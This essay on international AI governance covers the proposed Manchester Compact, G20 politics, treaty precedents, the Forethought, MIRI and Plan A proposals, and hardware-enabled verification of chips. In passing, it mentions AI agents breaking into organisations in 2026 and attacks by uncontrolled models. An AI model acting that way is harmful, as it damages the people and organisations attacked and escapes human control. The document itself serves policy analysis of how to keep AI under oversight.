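Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes leaders will sign at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
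- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The British institute has promised details of new international standards, for discussion, before G20 leaders meet near Miami in December 2026. The standards matter because the guardrails are too general to test. The second guardrail, on incident reporting, is the easiest to turn into a rule, since a government can set a deadline for reports and fine a company that misses it. The US–China channel would need the same kind of domestic reporting. The first guardrail, on control, is the hardest because a government cannot honestly promise a degree of control that its scientists do not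 know how to achieve, and the institute said in its letter that it had found no reliable evidence that present techniques would work on much stronger models.

Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In a UN speech reported in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he recalled that the G20 had used small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into practice at home. That method suits a body that cannot compel its members. But agreement was easier in 2008 because banks were already failing in many member countries and most governments wanted roughly the same rescue.

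On 1 September 2026 Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that the American government would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day G20 ministers in North Carolina unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that favour separate rules for each industry over new AI regulators. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that leaders are due to adopt them in Miami. China, Russia and the EU all agreed to the text, although InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned about recent attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination.

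Unanimity on the Carolina Principles is weak evidence that the G20 could agree on the Compact. Under the principles, governments mostly agree to refrain from things that many of them were not planning to do, so the principles were easy to accept. The two texts could coexist in theory, because existing institutes could do the checking that the third guardrail requires. In practice, the American delegation could cite the principles to oppose any proposal for a common inspector.

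The stated American position is unclear. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but by late November he was promising guardrails with Xi. InfoCom reports that his administration has also acted at home, temporarily stopping two Anthropic models in June on security grounds. These positions are consistent if the administration mainly objects to international bodies that could constrain American companies, rather than to controls as such. That would leave room for a bilateral deal with China but little room for a compact.

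The G20 works by consensus, so an objection from any of its 21 members could weaken the text. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration drafted without it, according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. An American official called this shameful. Burnham could try the same in Manchester. A climate paragraph still guides other countries' policies if the United States ignores it, but an AI compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over frontier developers.

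Russia is a further complication because it remains a member, but British sanctions prevent Vladimir Putin from attending. Asked whether Britain could get the United States and China to agree on supervising AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Burnham*, 2026). He has also acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the summit to act. A year is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress, and a precise standard could be out of date before leaders sign it.

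### Whether governments have to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding rules only after a serious crisis, and this record fits that expectation. A crisis makes the danger harder for leaders to ignore and voters more willing to accept the burdens of acting. Two nuclear examples support this view. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted a treaty requiring them to tell one another about accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

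The Chernobyl case also shows why weak bodies can matter before a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, and governments had largely ignored them. After the accident, negotiators could turn the guidelines into a treaty within months because much of the text was already written. If AI follows the same course, the British standards and the incident channel may be more useful as drafts for a treaty than as commitments.

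Looking only at successful treaties makes crises seem more likely to produce agreements than they are. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. They postponed its most disputed part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, and the United States stayed out. A crisis may also turn governments against one another. If an AI system caused a disaster and rival governments suspected each other of planning it, they might race harder to develop AI.

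The incidents of 2026 are a small test of whether crises lead to treaties. AI agents broke into several organisations over the summer, and by the end of November the results included a one-page accord among companies, a dialogue without published rules and a British proposal. Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that none of these incidents was comparable to Chernobyl. That may be right, but it makes their argument hard to refute, because any crisis that doesn't produce a treaty can be called too small. Relying on a larger crisis is also dangerous, because an AI disaster might leave governments unable to learn from it.

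### Many bodies or one

Other researchers are less troubled by the present confusion. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues at the Brookings Institution prefer a network of cooperating bodies to a single central one. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick make the related argument that AI raises too many different problems, and the great powers disagree too much, for one organisation to handle everything. They add that separate bodies can specialise, start with willing members and correct one another's mistakes.

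Having several AI bodies also means that some can survive when others fail. This protects against the weaknesses of a particular secretariat or voting rule much better than against a great power's loss of interest, because the bodies depend on many of the same governments. Suppose three bodies each have a 30% chance of failing within five years. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a single event, such as an American withdrawal from all such work, ends all three, and that each otherwise has a 12.5% chance of failing by itself. Each body still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail rises to about 20%.

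The main drawback is that governments can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, which political scientists call forum shopping. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, voted against the UN panel and then endorsed the voluntary language agreed in New Delhi. China supports the UN and may build its own organisation, but stays outside the network of institutes that test models together. Both governments can still cite their support for some body as evidence that they cooperate.

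So far the advantage has been modest. When the summits shifted their focus away from severe risks, the institutes kept testing for them, and the OECD took in the Global Partnership's experts when governments no longer wanted to pay for two programmes. In each case, research and discussion moved from one body to another. None of the bodies has ever adopted a binding limit on a frontier model, so no such limit has had to survive a similar move.

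## Terms that could hold a weak AI body together

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the Basel Committee on bank regulation and the Antarctic Treaty have each lasted for decades, although none of them has a central authority that can force its members to comply. Founders of an AI body could borrow some of their terms without copying a whole institution. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes a similar approach, examining organisations in fields from aviation to finance to work out which of their functions AI needs. Every term has drawbacks, though, and for some terms these are greater in AI than they were elsewhere.

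### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and to stop importing products containing them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it followed the protocol's rules. Once most large markets had joined, the limits made joining the better choice for the remaining countries, and a country that withdrew would have faced them too.

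Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the original limits, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover poorer countries' added cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, and by 1992 both had joined. In the six-laboratory example, such payments failed because the payers did better by leaving. The protocol's richer members had a strong reason to stay because they expected to gain far more from a healthy ozone layer than they paid.

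If the protocol's members cannot reach consensus on stricter limits for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. The new limits also bind the members that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have so far agreed on every adjustment by consensus, perhaps because they knew that a vote was possible, so nobody has tested whether an outvoted government would obey.

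Some economists think these terms mattered less than the low cost of giving up CFCs. American officials estimated in the 1980s that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, or about $3.6 trillion if others did. In the six-laboratory notation, c was far below b for the United States, so it did not need a treaty to act. DuPont, the largest producer, was working on substitutes and stood to sell more of them if the rules also bound its competitors. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, some of which saved money.

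Cheap substitutes explain rich countries' early cuts well, and most of those cuts came before ratification, as Downs and colleagues pointed out. They explain less well why more than a hundred developing countries joined, since those countries had less money to invest in new equipment and used much smaller amounts of CFCs. Trade limits and the fund probably mattered most for them, but it is hard to say which mattered more because both took effect at about the same time.

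Scientists could also detect violations of the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air, which required nobody's permission and did not depend on the treaty's terms. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. An AI training run leaves far fewer traces that outsiders can measure.

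An AI body could copy the trade limits by reserving advanced chips and access to members' markets for countries that follow its rules. But it would lose members by doing so. A country able to make its own chips might build a separate industry instead of joining, and the body would then have less influence over it than before.

### Banking rules without legal force

The central banks of the leading Western economies and Japan founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. The committee writes standards for banks, but they have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The best known, from 1988, required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard,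 though most had no seat on the committee.

National adoption solves much of the enforcement problem, because a bank regulator can fine a bank or close it. Lenders also put pressure on weak banks by comparing capital ratios and charging them more, and a foreign regulator may refuse a licence to a bank from a country with lax rules.

The power of two financial centres is a rival explanation for the committee's success. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, which raised the prospect of applying it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other members accepted a broader version within the year. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue that the accord mainly served American banks by burdening their Japanese competitors. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but market pressure better explains why small countries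 with few international banks copied the rules.

The Basel Committee has had less success in getting its largest members to follow its standards. It began reviewing members' rules in 2012 and graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" in 2014, but the EU faced no penalty. Britain and the EU have since postponed parts of the newest standards, partly because the United States had not settled its own version. AI developers' safety policies allow a similar retreat when they let a company relax its safeguards after a rival does.

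A standard that investors watch can also measure the wrong thing. In July 2007 the British bank Northern Rock announced a higher dividend because, under new Basel rules, it appeared to have more capital than it needed. By September it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself and needed emergency support from the Bank of England.

AI has no measure of safety as widely accepted as the capital ratio is in banking, and the United States has no agency that licenses and inspects AI developers the way regulators license and inspect banks. If governments created both, a small committee could write common rules without a treaty. But this would concentrate power in the countries with the largest markets, which would set rules that everyone else had to follow.

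### Inspection where there was little to hide

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and puts the territorial claims of seven countries on hold. Voting members decide by consensus. A country that joins later gets a vote only if it does substantial research there, so countries that contribute get a say in decisions that others do not.

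Under the Antarctic Treaty, any voting member can send observers to any station at any time without permission. American observers inspected Soviet stations in early 1964, when inspections of comparable sites at home were unthinkable. Governments could accept this because research stations held few secrets and the treaty required them to give up very little. No country had found anything in Antarctica worth the cost of extracting. The treaty's modest demands are therefore as good an explanation for its long life as the inspections.

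Consensus has had mixed effects in the Antarctic Treaty system. In 1988 members completed a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 members adopted a mining ban instead, so the power to block led to a stricter rule. In a linked body that regulates fishing, however, Russia and China have blocked large marine reserves off East Antarctica for more than a decade. As fishing there becomes more valuable, members are being asked to give up more and are finding it harder to reach decisions.

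The most important sites for AI inspections hold the most valuable secrets, so inspectors could begin with facts that reveal little, such as how many chips a data centre contains and how much electricity it uses. Checking compliance with rules about how developers train their models would require deeper access, which would expose secrets.

### Three proposals for AI

Several researchers have designed AI agreements that would be much deeper than anything governments have accepted.

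*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a consortium of governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The consortium would be modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and its details as almost certainly wrong, but those details make the plan possible to test.

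In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop before anyone builds AI far more capable than people. MIRI considers such AI likely to cause human extinction.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. The scenario recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

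| | Intelsat-style consortium | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why join?** | Votes, profits and chips; countries that refuse its training limit lose AI trade | Fear of superintelligence; access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort | Fear of losing the race or losing control of AI |
| **Why comply?** | Founders share kill switches and the keys to the model | Inspectors, then sanctions or stronger measures | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
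| **Who can block?** | The United States; any four of the nine founders on major decisions | In effect, the United States and China | In effect, the United States and China |
| **What happens on exit?** | The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause | The halt should last until the danger passes, perhaps for decades | A breakdown could destroy computing power on both sides |

### An American majority in the consortium

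The nine founders of Forethought's consortium would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

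Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders, including the United States, would together have 67% of the votes, just over the threshold. Without votes from non-founders, almost any founder could block a major decision.

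The United States could still hold a two-thirds majority by itself if companies bought the whole 23% and the consortium counted only countries' votes. It would then have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. The founders' separate vote would be the only check on the United States, and Forethought's draft treaty text omits that vote.

Forethought deliberately accepts American dominance. It expects influence over a few important decisions to give other countries most of the benefits of an international project. It also expects day-to-day American control to make the plan more acceptable in Washington and prevent delays. American leaders would also gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential suppliers to the chip industry, so they could threaten to withhold equipment if the United States went ahead without them.

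For outsiders, the plan works much like the Montreal Protocol. A country would be in good standing if it did not attack members and never trained a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the consortium's permission. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, and it might prefer its own project to a junior place in an American one.

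The hardest problem is that the United States could seize the consortium's work once AGI existed. Forethought would therefore put half of the data centres in other countries, give every founder's leaders access to kill switches, and split the encrypted model so that nobody could unlock it without two-thirds of the founders. The kill switches and encryption would have to keep working in buildings that American forces could enter.

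The original Intelsat is a partly encouraging precedent. The American member began with 61% of the votes in 1964, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40%. The United States gave up its majority while it still needed other countries as customers and partners. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes a similar move from a first treaty to a permanent one, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the country that controls AGI might need its partners much less. The paper does not claim that its model is clearly better than the alternatives.

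### A halt led by two governments

Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the consortium's threshold. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover training runs as large as those for some models already available in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

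The draft's limit, like the audit threshold, would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient methods. Inspectors would interview some of the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do this research, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

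Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. They want as few governments as possible to have a say over changes, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. A two-member council avoids the delay of a large consensus body, but each government would in effect have a veto. Other countries would be subject to rules made by these two, though Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join because of American and Chinese influence, benefits for members and, where necessary, sanctions.

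A country's reasons to comply depend on how well inspectors can detect violations. Finke considers a similar limit in a world where members cannot switch off one another's data centres, and expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation would matter most if countries with and without advanced AI still had a lot to gain from trading with each other. The MIRI draft relies on more than reputation. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would locate existing chips, and governments could respond to a violation with sanctions and then with unspecified stronger measures.

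But the chips would still exist, so a country that abandoned the agreement could restart quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the other countries might have little time to respond (the response window in Gan's model). Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give those countries a decade or more, but would end the permitted uses of AI. Scher and colleagues compromise by accepting the risk of a quick restart to preserve those uses.

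What the draft bans has no cheap substitute, unlike the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspectors could learn secrets, the public would lose useful inventions, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks, but concede that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

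### Plan A and the threat to destroy computing power

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States and China would move almost all AI chips to licensed data centres, which each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 300,000 H100s, a large stock if one government held most of it.

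Each country would also be able to destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the problem this is meant to solve. The world keeps adding chips while the deal lasts, so a race after the deal broke down would be much faster and more dangerous than one today. Forethought considers this risk a small drawback of the deal for someone who thinks the current race will almost certainly end in extinction, but a serious one for someone who puts the chance at 10%.

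A threat this severe is useful only against severe violations. Suppose that losing its computing power would do a country 10 units of harm and that a rival's violation, if real, would do it 40. The country should carry out the threat only if it is more than 25% sure that the violation happened. If the violation would do only 5 units of harm, the country should never carry out the threat, and the rival could commit one small violation after another.

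The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of such destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. In general, the scenario's governments prohibit what most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The critic argues that countries sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by power, and that they would hesitate to expose their economies without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

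The critic also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might destroy both sides' computing power to gain an advantage.

One of Plan A's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had chosen well. The creator argued that openness about research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one. This is a fair reply to the charge that Plan A is worse than nothing, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign. A procedure for settling disputes will be hard to design, because any voting rule that gave other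 countries the deciding vote could also drive away the United States or China.

China's reasons to join are uncertain too. Plan A assumes that a growing American lead will frighten the Chinese government, but the critic doubts that a confident China will see an eight-month gap as a threat to its survival. The plan's creator replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

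Monitoring would also reach far beyond governments and developers. The critic says that the plan guarantees complete privacy for only a tiny share of AI use and that governments could read most of the rest. The creator answered that the plan would still work with much more private use. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the verification systems the plan needs do not exist, although the scenario has governments monitoring nearly all AI computing power within about three years.

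### Chips that can prove how people use them

Better hardware could make inspection less intrusive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof case that would hold an AI chip and a second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could then issue a signed statement, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model or the exact amount. If someone opened the case, a sensor would trigger the erasure of the signing keys and could permanently disable the chip.

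Rival governments would have to trust the device. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same project, suggests that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and testing three in every thousand would raise the chance to 95%.

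Nobody has yet deployed this hardware for an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. Older chips would lack the hardware, so governments would still have to find and monitor them.

*International Security Applications* compares two ways of using the hardware. In a verification agreement, the chips only produce evidence. A government can break the rules at any time, but it can then no longer prove that it is complying, and the others can respond. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and changing the rules requires signatures from several governments.

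### When breaking the agreement pays

The paper's model has two rival powers. The agreement is worth 1 to each, and victory in an AI race is worth V. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let d be the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the power that breaks the agreement first wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Neither power gains by breaking the agreement if

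V × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the danger is 10%, then w must be below 1/1.35, or about 74%. The agreement also holds if victory is worth less than that or the danger is greater. (The paper's main text rounds the 74% to 75% and misprints the condition on victory as *at least* 1.5 times. The appendix correctly has *at most*.)

| Value of victory (V) | Danger 10% | Danger 33% | Danger 50% |
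|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | Any | Any |
| 1.5 | 74% | Any | Any |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | Any |
| 3 | 37% | 50% | 67% |

*The agreement holds if the first to break it has less than this chance of winning*

Two evenly matched powers would each have a 50% chance in an open race, and breaking the agreement first should not lower it. Where the table shows 50% or less, no agreement can hold, however good the monitoring. The value of victory therefore matters a great deal, and nobody can measure it. If d exceeds 1 − 1/V, the agreement holds even if the first to break it is sure to win. (The appendix gives this limit as 1/V, which does not follow from its own condition.)

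The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it values losing to a rival at 0, the same as a catastrophe, and most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to 68%. A power that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning an open race and valued victory at 1.5, it would join only if it put the danger above about 17% or if its rival offered it better terms. As in other assurance games, each power also has to trust the other.

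The paper concludes that verification agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets. When monitors detect a breach, the other power can abandon the limits at once, which keeps w close to 50%. Under a ruleset, a government that secretly found a way around the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips still blocked the same work.

Rulesets are better than verification when a sudden collapse is the greater danger. A government that leaves a verification agreement can immediately use a large stock of unrestricted chips, whereas one that leaves a ruleset agreement may have to make new chips first, which gives the others time to react. Rulesets would also be safer if a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage, though according to the paper this is not plausible at present.

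### The veto returns

A ruleset has to change as AI changes. In the paper's basic version, a small group of major powers must all sign every update. This protects each power from rules aimed at it, but it also gives each a veto, so the government least worried about AI would decide how strict new rules could be.

The veto would be more powerful than in an ordinary consensus body because the rules would expire. Each update might last three months, to prevent anyone from continuing to use an old version, and the chips would stop working if no new update arrived. Suppose five governments must sign each update, and each has a 95% chance of signing, independently of the others. The chance that all five sign all four updates in a year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In most years, at least one refusal would shut down AI chips everywhere. A government that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own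 chips could refuse to sign and disable only its rivals' chips.

The paper proposes letting a majority extend the current rules when members cannot agree on new ones. If any three of the five governments could do this, the chance of a shutdown would fall to about 0.5% a year. The drawback is slower decisions, since the old rules would stay in force while the technology advanced. A majority could also secretly sign an extension for its own chips after agreeing to stricter rules for everyone. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government could claim to have lost the ones it had moved to a secret site.

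Governments could instead adopt changes by a large majority, as the Montreal Protocol allows. A major power that could not block a change would then risk a rule that slowed the type of chip it used most, so it would probably demand a veto before joining. Smaller countries would object to having no say if only the major powers could sign. The paper suggests giving them one shared signature, which would add another veto.

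A permanent set of basic permissions would make a deadlock less harmful. Chips could run small computations and models that governments had already approved, even after the other rules expired. Hospitals and businesses would keep their AI, and only frontier research would stop. According to the paper, this would be very hard to build into early versions, and major powers would be unlikely to accept an indefinite halt to their research.
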